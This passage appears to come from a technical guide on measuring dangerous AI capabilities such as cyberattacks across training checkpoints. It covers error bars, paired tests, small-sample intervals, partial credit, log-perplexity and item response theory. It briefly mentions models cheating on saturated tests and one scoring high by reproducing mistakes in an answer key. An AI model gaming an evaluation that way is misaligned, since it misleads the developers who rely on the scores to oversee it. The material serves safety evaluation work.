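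Taking the highest score from several checkpoints, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6, can inflate the result by chance. By the same arithmetic, if five equally able checkpoints each took the 40-task test above, the highest score would be about 9 points too high on average.

### What repeated attempts can and can't fix

The formula gives the same 7.9 points whenever the average score is 50%, but the error can come from different sources. If $x_i$ is the model's chance of solving task $i$, the variance of a single result is

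$$p(1-p)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(x_i)}_{\text{differences between tasks}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\,[x_i(1-x_i)]}_{\text{chance in the attempts}}.$$

More attempts per task reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance in the attempts. If the model always solves half of these 40 tasks and never solves the other half, it will score exactly 50% every time, so more attempts have no such uncertainty to reduce. The score is still an uncertain estimate of performance on other tasks of the same kind, because another set might contain more tasks the model can solve.

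The table gives the standard error, in points, for 40 tasks with an average score of 50%:

| The model's chance on each task | 1 attempt per task | 4 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 7.9 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 7.9 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Half at 100%, half at 0% | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

A common mistake is to count 10 attempts at 40 tasks as 400 independent results. This gives a standard error of 2.5 points, which is right only if all the tasks are equally hard. Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each task, then computing the standard error across the 40 averages.

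Real agent tests seem to lie between the extremes. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If every task had been equally hard, the standard deviation would have been about 2.1 points. Chance in the attempts therefore accounted for roughly half of the variance, though ten runs give only a rough estimate.

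### Comparing checkpoints task by task

Suppose one checkpoint solves 20 of 40 tasks and a later one solves 26. Based on the totals alone, the difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11 and could easily be luck. But the developer also knows which tasks each checkpoint solved. If the later one solved the same 20 and six more, all six changes were improvements. Chance would produce six changes in the same direction only about 3% of the time. If it instead solved 12 new tasks and failed 6 that the earlier one had solved, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 24% of the time.

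This is a paired comparison. For larger tests, Miller computes it from the difference $d_i$ between the two checkpoints' scores on each task:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference. The more the checkpoints succeed and fail on the same tasks, the smaller the error. The paired comparison needs no extra test runs, as long as the developer keeps the result of every task rather than just the total.

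A worked example in the paper understates how much pairing reduces the variance. The two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the example gives a reduction of a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. The paper's own formula gives a reduction of half, to 1/12. The number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference should therefore be about 727, not the paper's estimate of about 969.

How much pairing helps depends on how much chance affects the attempts. Wang compared many pairs of language models and found that, on most tests, the paired standard error of a difference is about equal to the ordinary standard error of one score. By this rule of thumb, pairing reduces the detectable difference on 40 tasks from 31 points to about 22.

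Pairing helps more when a developer also averages several attempts. Without either method, a difference between two typical models on HumanEval has to be about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Either method alone lowers this to 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4. A difference has to be somewhat larger than these thresholds to be detected with 80% power.

Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints can also help detect small differences. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using paired results on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. When he averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging this way reduces the effect of drift between checkpoints as well as chance variation in the attempts.

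### Tasks that share a source

The formulas above treat tasks as independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks. Many of CyberGym's flaws come from the same software projects, and familiarity with a project's code may help a model on all of that project's flaws. A second flaw from the same project therefore provides less new information than a flaw from another project.

Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly scores within a group are correlated. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions based on 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The test was therefore only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

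To plan a test, it is easier to use a formula from survey research. If each group has $m$ tasks and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked such predictions against real results. In a mathematics test made by changing the names and numbers in template questions, $\rho$ was about 0.74. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a $\rho$ of about 0.04.

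Cybench's 40 challenges come from four hacking competitions. If each supplied ten, the standard error of 7.9 points would grow to about 9 with the lower correlation and about 22 with the higher one. The real figure is probably closer to 9, since challenges from one competition are not variants of a single template. A developer can check this with results from earlier models. Qiu found that public results from ten earlier systems were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one, and that results from three were nearly as good.

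With very few groups, a developer can't make this correction reliably from the new results alone. Qiu tried resampling whole software projects, a method closely related to clustered standard errors. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. For a benchmark with four sources, it is safer to estimate $\rho$ from earlier models' results.

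### Intervals for very small tests

Miller's usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. On a very small test, the interval can be meaningless. For 9 successes in 10 attempts, it runs from 71% to 109%. For 10 in 10, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty.

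Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals fail. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with known success rates, using 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions per set. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. Bootstrap intervals, made by resampling the results many times, were also unreliable. The paper recommends against the normal approximation below a few hundred questions but gives no exact cutoff, because the number needed depends on the test.

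A better choice is the Wilson interval. It includes every true success rate that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from that true rate rather than from the observed score. For an observed share $\hat p$ and $z=1.96$, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

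For 7 successes in 10, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 40% to 89%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then updates on the results, runs from 39% to 89%.

Both intervals assume ten independent results with the same chance of success. Ten random tasks from a large pool meet this assumption, and the interval describes the whole pool. Ten attempts at one task can also meet it, but the interval describes only that task. If experts picked the ten tasks because they looked especially dangerous, no formula can extend the result to tasks they didn't pick.

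### What zero successes mean

A model that fails every attempt may still have the ability. If it has a chance $p$ of success on each attempt, it fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model solves 0 of 10 tasks, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 26%, and for 0 of 40 it is about 7%. A 7% average over many tasks could mean that the model reliably solves about 3 in every 40. To get the bound below 1%, a developer would need about 300 failures in a row.

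The bound applies only to the checkpoint tested. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of training AI agents, initially reported 0 successes in 14 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 19% on the success rate. When the researchers repeated the same training with five random seeds, success rates ranged from 0 to 86%, so they withdrew their most distinctive claim. A developer can't assume that a model from a new training run will fail at a task because the model from an earlier run did.

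One success can be far more informative than one failure. If a model carries out a full attack that nobody thought it could, and the developer rules out cheating, that single case shows the model can sometimes succeed. Wang accepts this reasoning but argues that after the initial surprise, developers need ordinary statistics again to interpret small tests. One success in ten gives a Wilson interval from 2% to 40%, which gives little information about how often an attacker could rely on the model.

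### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated company network, The Last Ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that the earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that a newer one completed it in 6 of 10.

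These counts do not establish that the newer checkpoint is more capable, even though its success rate is double the older one's. If the checkpoints were equally capable, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly 37% of the time. This is the p-value from Fisher's exact test, which doesn't need the normal approximation. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes out of 10 for a p-value below 5%.

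The counts don't show that the checkpoints were equally good either. Bowyer and colleagues describe Fisher's test as overly cautious on small samples and prefer a Bayesian comparison. If every success rate is assumed to be equally likely beforehand, there is about a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint's true rate is higher. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 60. A developer could reasonably start deeper testing based on a 90% probability, but it would be weak support for a public claim that the model had improved.

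Other evidence points to a real improvement. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never did. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, an exact test combining both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an early version close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and a much stronger one from April.

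The number of steps completed could add evidence, because an attempt that stops at step 31 of 32 counts as a failure just like one that stops at step 5. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. Its three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failures averaged about 18. AISI graphs the newer checkpoint's steps but doesn't state the average in the text.

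Suppose the newer checkpoint's four failures also stopped at around step 18. Its average would then be about 26 steps, but the increase would come entirely from the three extra completions and add no evidence beyond them. If its failures instead reached step 28 on average, the overall average would be about 30. If failed attempts typically vary by five steps, that increase would be about three times its standard error. Step counts are therefore most useful when failed attempts also get further. Each attempt still counts as one result, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

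Detecting a true rise from 30% to 60% with 80% power would take 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so testing one checkpoint could use as many as five billion.

### Choosing a remedy

Whether more attempts or more tasks help depends on what the developer wants to learn. The table compares them for a model whose chances of success on the tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two checkpoints' chances, as in Miller's example. The last two columns give the smallest change, in percentage points, that the test would detect with 80% power.

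| Test for each checkpoint | Attempts | Change on tasks of this kind | Change on these tasks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, different for each checkpoint | 40 | 31 | — |
| 40 tasks, same for both | 40 | 29 | 26 |
| Same 40 tasks, four attempts each | 160 | 18 | 13 |
| Same 160 tasks, one attempt each | 160 | 14 | 13 |
| Same 40 tasks, ten attempts each | 400 | 15 | 8 |
| Same 400 tasks, one attempt each | 400 | 9 | 8 |

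If a developer only wants to know whether the model has improved at these particular tasks, four attempts at 40 tasks are as good as one attempt at 160. For conclusions about the wider ability, it is better to spread the same number of attempts over more tasks. Neighbouring checkpoints probably have a correlation above 0.5, so their results should fall between the two columns. The table leaves out drift, which adding tasks or attempts can't reduce.

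New tasks are expensive when experts have to write and check them, so a developer with 40 good cyber tasks will usually start by repeating attempts at those tasks. Detecting small changes still takes many runs. Considering only random variation between attempts, and assuming a typical amount of it, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that a 500-task test needs about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference.

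Multiple-choice tests during pretraining often don't need repeated attempts. Miller suggests scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which eliminates random variation between attempts. For agent tests, partial credit such as ExploitBench's flags can have a similar benefit.

Bayesian intervals are worth using on small tests, but they do not reduce the uncertainty they describe. A developer could make them narrower by starting from the previous model's score instead of treating every success rate as equally likely. This would be risky for dangerous capabilities, because the old score would pull down the new estimate after a sudden jump, when the developer most needs to see the change. Bowyer and colleagues treat every success rate as equally likely, and also provide Bayesian methods for grouped tasks and paired comparisons.

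Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, is a poor remedy. A task that the model solves 60% of the time can become one it always solves, and a task it solves 40% of the time can become one it always fails. The error then comes from the choice of tasks instead of the attempts. Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero, and its results still varied from run to run.

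## Scores near zero and scores near the maximum

If every task on a test is too hard or too easy for the model, the score hardly changes as the model's ability grows. Adding tasks of the same difficulty narrows the error bar but doesn't solve this, because the model will mostly fail or pass the new tasks as it did the old ones. The remedies are to score the same tasks in finer detail or to use tasks closer to the model's level.

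### How a flat score hides progress

Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right and has the same chance $p$ of getting each one right. Its chance of finishing is then $p^{10}$. If training raises $p$ from 50% to 80%, the model has become much better at every step, but its chance of finishing has risen from 0.1% to only about 11%. Raising $p$ another ten points, to 90%, adds 24 points to the score, more than twice as much as the previous thirty did.

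| Success per step | Chance of finishing | At least one success on 40 such tasks | Average steps before the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 4% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 22% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 68% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 99% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 34.9% | nearly 100% | 5.9 |
| 95% | 59.9% | nearly 100% | 7.6 |

A developer who tested one checkpoint with a 50% success rate per step and another with a 60% rate would see both score zero about three times in four.

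Multiple-choice tests have the same problem when scores are near chance. A model that knows 4% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options scores 28% on average. On 300 questions, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so the developer could not tell this model from one that knows nothing.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects tasks, including arithmetic, on which models scored near chance up to a certain scale and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities behaved like this, tests on early checkpoints would give no warning.

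Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Models in the GPT-3 family seemed to learn arithmetic suddenly when only a completely correct answer counted, but they improved smoothly with size when scored by how many tokens of the answer were wrong. The researchers also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only for ranking the right option first.

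This doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by their size. On several tests, performance stayed near chance until the prediction error fell below a certain level. On multiple-choice tests, this happened even with smoother metrics. The lettered answer format could explain part of this flat stretch, since it delayed progress on MMLU in the runs of Madaan and colleagues.

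*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) explains another difficulty in predicting benchmark scores. The probability that a model gives to the correct option tends to change predictably with scale, but whether the model chooses that option also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which are harder to predict. If the correct option rises from 10% to 20%, the model answers correctly when the most probable wrong option is at 18%, but not when it is at 25%.

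Both sides accept that scores on whole tasks can jump. Developers need to know whether something measurable rises earlier, and on tasks with many steps it often does. But a smooth metric doesn't show when the jump will happen. If a developer forecasts that success per step will reach 90% by the end of training, give or take 5 points, the chance of finishing a ten-step task could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The jump itself also matters, since an attack that fails at the ninth step may do little harm. And a smooth metric covers only the task it scores, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to test.

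### Credit for steps and repeated attempts

Partial credit is the most direct way to measure progress when scores are near zero. In the ten-step example, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 70% increases the average number of completed steps from 1.0 to 2.3. With 40 such tasks, that increase is about 2.8 standard errors, just enough for an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer who counted only finished tasks would expect none at the first checkpoint and one at the second.

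A score that gives partial credit for each completed step depends mostly on the early steps. A model that usually fails at step 3 rarely attempts step 7, so the developer learns little about whether it could do step 7. The developer can instead start some attempts partway through, with the earlier steps already done, to measure a success rate for each step. Multiplying these rates gives a rough estimate of the model's chance of finishing the whole task. The estimate may be too high because a prepared starting point is tidier than what the model would have left itself, or too low if the model could go back and fix mistakes.

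The steps also have to be necessary. If a model can reach the goal by another route, a strong attempt may earn few points. If the first steps are trivial, every checkpoint earns the same points for them. ExploitBench handles this fairly well because its flags indicate growing control over the program rather than steps in a prescribed method.

Repeated attempts help when a model succeeds rarely but not never. With 30 attempts at each ten-step task, the share of tasks solved at least once would be about 3% at 50% success per step, 17% at 60%, 58% at 70% and 97% at 80%. Pass@30 therefore changes most where pass@1 is almost flat, whereas near the ceiling it changes less than pass@1. The number of successes is also worth recording. With 30 attempts at each of 40 tasks, a model would succeed about once at 50% per step, seven times at 60% and 34 times at 70%.

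That takes 1,200 attempts per checkpoint, which is practical for short programming problems but not for an attack on a simulated network. It also relies on the attempts being independent. A model that lacks a fact it needs will fail for the same reason every time, so the thirtieth attempt provides almost no new information.

### The probability of the correct answer

If a question has a known answer, a tester can skip the model's own output and look up how probable the model found the correct text. Bits-per-byte does this:

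$$\text{BPB}=-\frac{1}{B}\log_2 p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question}),$$

where $B$ is the length of the answer in bytes. Suppose the correct answer is ten bytes long. If the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024, the result is 1.0 bit per byte, and if the probability rises to 1 in 32, the result falls to 0.5. The model might write a wrong answer both times, so its accuracy would stay at zero although the correct answer had become 32 times as likely.

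Heineman and colleagues compared this metric with the usual scores on models of about a billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. For decision accuracy, the small models had 150 million parameters. Random guessing would give a decision accuracy of 50%.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits-per-byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits-per-byte |
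|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

The gains were largest on mathematics and programming, where small models solve almost nothing. PIQA, on which even small models score above chance, gained little. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of all the benchmarks. The team also used small models to forecast the results of a 13-billion-parameter model. The forecast error shrank on 73.3% of benchmarks and grew on the rest, in some cases by a lot. On SQuAD, a reading test, it rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

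The paper calculates decision accuracy by ranking the small and large models on the same metric. The 76.7% on GSM8K therefore measures how well small models' bits-per-byte predicted the order of the larger models' bits-per-byte. A developer who wants to know how many problems a later checkpoint will solve still has to convert bits-per-byte into problems solved, and the jumps occur in that conversion.

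Bits-per-byte can also improve for reasons unrelated to dangerous knowledge, such as better command of technical English. A developer who uses it on questions about dangerous biology should also measure it on harmless biology questions written in the same style. If both scores improve at the same rate, the model is probably just getting better at scientific text.

The metric suits tests like WMDP, where each question has one short correct answer. An agent task may have thousands of valid solutions, and a model can find a working attack very different from the one the designers wrote down. The probability of the designers' version would then measure how closely the model's usual approach matches theirs. Much of an agent's text also depends on what its tools return, which differs between attempts. A model trained to reason before it answers may give the correct answer a low probability without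 that reasoning, yet reach it reliably after a page of reasoning. For agent tasks, it is more practical to extract questions with a single right answer, such as which function contains the flaw, and score those during pretraining.

### Fine-tuning a checkpoint to see further ahead

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when scores on a task would jump above chance, before any model had made the jump. They found that fine-tuning on the task makes the jump appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear earlier still. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the results, and extrapolated to the point where a model would make the jump without fine-tuning.

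The method was tested on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, on which larger models were already known to succeed. In some cases it correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would score above chance. For a single model, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens it has read, so it increases about fourfold between a checkpoint a quarter of the way through training and the end.

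Those models were small and none of the tests involved an agent, so the result is useful today mainly for the idea. Applying the idea to dangerous capabilities means creating a copy of the model that is better at the dangerous task, which the developer then has to guard. It is also hard to tell whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. Giving an older, finished model the same fine-tuning helps distinguish the two. If the older model reaches the same score, the examples probably taught most of the ability.

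### Tracking log-perplexity

Even a very weak model's prediction error on ordinary text falls as it learns, so this measure avoids the floor that task scores have near zero. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to training based on log-perplexity, a measure of this error, and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

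The argument for this is based on what OpenAI's models could do at each level. At about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) they could converse fluently, at about 0.91 (GPT-4) they could reason productively step by step, and below 0.8 they had major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The same measure covered all of these models, although a test that suited GPT-3.5 would have been useless for the last of them.

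This pattern was seen in hindsight, and OpenAI concedes that log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, so it can't be used to predict which ability will come next. As thezvi points out, everything in AI improves over time, so a fall in log-perplexity and a jump in mathematical ability would coincide even if they were only loosely related.

A bigger problem is that log-perplexity misses the gains from reasoning. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and its base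 model's log-perplexity. At the same log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall.

By this estimate, someone watching only the base model would miss about half of the progress, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The sample is small, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models. The estimate is also for general ability, and the share missed could well be higher for cyberattacks, where reinforcement learning with automatic checks has helped a great deal.

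Log-perplexity measures error per token, so it isn't directly comparable between companies that use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 100-byte passage equally well, with a total error of 20. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 25 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.80, and if the other cuts it into 33, it is 0.61. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, argues that this effect alone would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's. Dividing the error by the number of bytes instead removes the difference. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's tokenizer and test text, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the result for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

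The choice of text can also affect the result. OpenAI used its own code, and thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. If newer models train on more code, they will predict code better without being equally better at everything else. But Ivanov, testing open-weight models, got much the same result with code, web text and a mixture of other material.

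Some of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a minimum above zero, and nobody knows what it is. On OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.6, but only a fifth if it were 0.3. OpenAI expects small improvements near the minimum to bring large gains in ability, so a curve that seems to level off is no reason to test less often.

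Outside responses mostly concern the proposed limits. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the limits alongside other measures, but think that post-training alone might turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers. They also show that log-perplexity can be a very poor measure of ability, since a model that could never produce the letter Z might be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied by publishing his company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls this kind of measure an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that a limit based on it would need further measures to make up for its drawbacks.

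Several of these objections don't apply when a developer tracks one model through pretraining, because the tokenizer and the test text stay the same and nobody has a reason to manipulate the score. Log-perplexity is then a good check on whether pretraining is going as planned. If it falls faster than expected, the developer has good reason to run tests earlier.

### Scores near the maximum

Small changes in score are as hard to interpret near the maximum as near zero. On a test of 40 tasks, a model at 95% fails two. If the next checkpoint fails only one, its underlying failure rate may have halved, or the difference may be chance. Some of the remaining failures may also come from errors in the test. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95%, and a model that scores higher has probably seen the key or learned to reproduce its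 mistakes.

The strongest models scored near the maximum on Cybench and the long-form virology tasks within a few releases. The usual response is to write harder tasks. This works, but early checkpoints score near zero on a test made up only of hard tasks. The developer then has an old test that can't show progress late in training and a new one that can't show it early. A test for a whole run needs tasks at many levels of difficulty, including some that no current model can do. A person has to solve those tasks first to confirm that they are possible.

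Finer scoring also helps when scores are near the maximum. Anthropic's speed-up tasks stayed informative because a program can always run a little faster. A developer can also record how many tokens or attempts a model needed, since a checkpoint that finishes the same attacks with a tenth as many is more dangerous even if its score is unchanged.

### Matching the questions to the model

Makers of school and university examinations have dealt with floors and ceilings for decades, using a set of methods called item response theory. Instead of counting correct answers, they estimate the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. A common version gives the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly as

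$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\right]}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. METR's time horizon uses a curve of the same shape but replaces difficulty with the time a person needs to complete the task. A further term can account for guessing on multiple-choice questions.

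How much a question adds to the estimate depends on the model taking it. The information it provides is

$$I_j(\theta)=a_j^2\,p(1-p),$$

which is greatest when the model has an even chance of getting it right. At a 95% chance, the same question provides about a fifth as much, so a developer would need five such questions to learn as much as from one at the right level.

Ability scores also stretch the ends of the scale. If all the questions are alike, going from 95% to 97.5% counts as the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 67%. This reflects late progress more fairly, but it stretches the error by the same amount. On a 40-task test, going from 95% to 97.5% means solving one more task, and no scoring formula can make that difference more reliable.

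Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) built on this in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They used the results of about a hundred existing models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of questions in six general benchmarks. When they tested a new checkpoint, a program chose each question to be as informative as possible given the current estimate of the checkpoint's ability. Early checkpoints therefore got mostly easy questions and later ones got harder questions, as happens with candidates in some computerised entrance exams.

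They tried it on checkpoints saved during the pretraining of six models. With 50 questions per test, the rank correlation between score and training time averaged 0.62 when questions were drawn at random and 0.86 when the program chose them. Scores also fluctuated less between neighbouring checkpoints. On MMLU, the method beat random selection while using fifty times fewer questions. It also mostly avoided questions whose answer key was wrong, since these tend to have low discrimination.

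Data on dangerous capabilities is hard to get. Results from eight models on a 40-task cyber test are too few to estimate two numbers per task reliably. A simpler version of the method that estimates only each task's difficulty needs less data. A developer with very few results could instead sort the tasks into three or four bands by how many earlier models solved them, and report each band separately.

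Comparing checkpoints task by task removes much of the error on small tests, but this is not possible when each checkpoint gets different questions. When a test has few tasks, it is better to run all of them every time. Choosing questions for each checkpoint is most useful with large pools such as WMDP or CyberGym, and less useful with The Last Ones.

Item response theory also assumes that a model which solves hard tasks will usually solve easier ones. A checkpoint that fails ordinary challenges but completes one very hard attack would get a middling ability score, and the developer might overlook the attack. Someone should review any success that is very unlikely under the fitted curve. If a model solves every task, its ability estimate has no upper limit, as with METR's longest tasks, so the developer needs harder tasks.

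### Replacing a benchmark

A developer who replaces one test with another between two checkpoints, such as LAB-Bench with LABBench2, can't tell whether the change in score came from the model or the test. The developer can avoid this by running both tests on the same checkpoints for a while, with the same tools and settings, before dropping the old one.

The overlap has to begin while the old test can still measure progress. If it is already near its maximum, the developer can use saved checkpoints from an earlier model. In this invented example, five checkpoints take two cyber tests of 200 tasks each:

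| Checkpoint | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 8% |
| 2 | 72% | 15% |
| 3 | 82% | 25% |
| 4 | 89% | 37% |
| 5 | 94% | 52% |

Both tests rank the checkpoints in the same order, which suggests that they measure related abilities. Between the first two checkpoints, the score on the old test rises by about 2.5 standard errors and the score on the new one by 2.2, so the old test separates them slightly better. Between the last two, the old test's score rises by 1.8 standard errors and the new one's by 3.1. The new test is clearly better at separating these later checkpoints, so the developer could run the old one less often.

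If the alert level on the old test was 85%, the matching score on the new one is roughly 30%, within a range of 25% to 37%. With 200 tasks, a score of 30% has a standard error of about 3 points, so 25% would be a sensible alert level for the new test. While the two tests overlap, reaching either alert level should start deeper testing.

The match between old and new scores may hold only for the models used to establish it. A model from another family, or one with much more reinforcement learning, might score 85% on the old test and 45% on the new one, so it is worth running both tests on at least one quite different model. If its scores don't fit the pattern, the tests are measuring different things, and the developer has to set the new alert level from scratch, for example by having experts work with a model that scores near it. Because the match may not hold for later models, the two sets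 of scores belong on separate graphs.

A retired test is still useful at a few important checkpoints. Every strong model should score near the maximum on it, so a drop to 80% usually means that a tool has broken or the model has begun to refuse. The developer can then fix the problem before trusting a low score on the new test.

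## Getting comparable scores from different checkpoints

A broken tool or a refusal lowers a model's score, and a better prompt can raise it, even when the model's ability hasn't changed. To compare checkpoints, a developer has to keep these effects the same for all of them or measure them.

### How scores move while ability stays the same

Early in training, the usual problem is the answer format. A model's score can jump once it learns to give what it already knows in a form the grader accepts, as with the lettered options on MMLU.

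Safety training can lower a model's score by making it refuse tasks. Anthropic compared successive checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on about 200 tasks and found eight on which a later checkpoint did much worse than an earlier one. On three weapons-related tasks, later checkpoints had begun to refuse, while the helpful-only version still scored highly. On a cyber test, the drop came from a quirk in how the model behaved with a short context window, and it disappeared with a longer one. Two AI research tests were close to saturation and easy to cheat on. Anthropic doesn't fully understand the drops on the other two tasks, both weapons-related, but a brief investigation suggested harmless variation in behaviour.

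Elicitation can matter more than any of this. On Anthropic's kernel task, an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's best speed-up, from 190× to 427×. The next model, Opus 4.7, reached only 372×, presumably with the standard scaffold. A developer who changed the scaffold between two checkpoints could therefore mistake its effect for a generational improvement in the model, although luck may explain some of the difference between these best scores.

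Reading failed attempts gives a rough idea of how much ability a test setup leaves hidden. METR reviewed about 150 failures by a GPT-4o-based agent in 2024 and judged that better scaffolding or further training could plausibly fix about half of them. The reviewers then took ten failed attempts and removed by hand the mistakes where the model jumped to a conclusion the evidence didn't support, and four of the ten succeeded. With so few attempts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 17% to 69%, but even the low end would noticeably change a score.

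### Keeping the test the same

There is no settled standard for running such comparisons. In CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), a network of national AI institutes, has since built on that draft with advice for outside evaluators, including advice on elicitation. The following procedure covers the main sources of false change between checkpoints:

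1. Fix the prompts, scaffold, tools, sampling settings, limits on time and tokens, benchmark version and grader, and save them with every score.
2. Rerun at least one saved reference checkpoint with every new batch of tests.
3. Test a helpful-only version of each important checkpoint.
4. Record refusals, unusable answers and broken runs separately from real failures.
5. When elicitation improves, rescore old checkpoints with the new setup.

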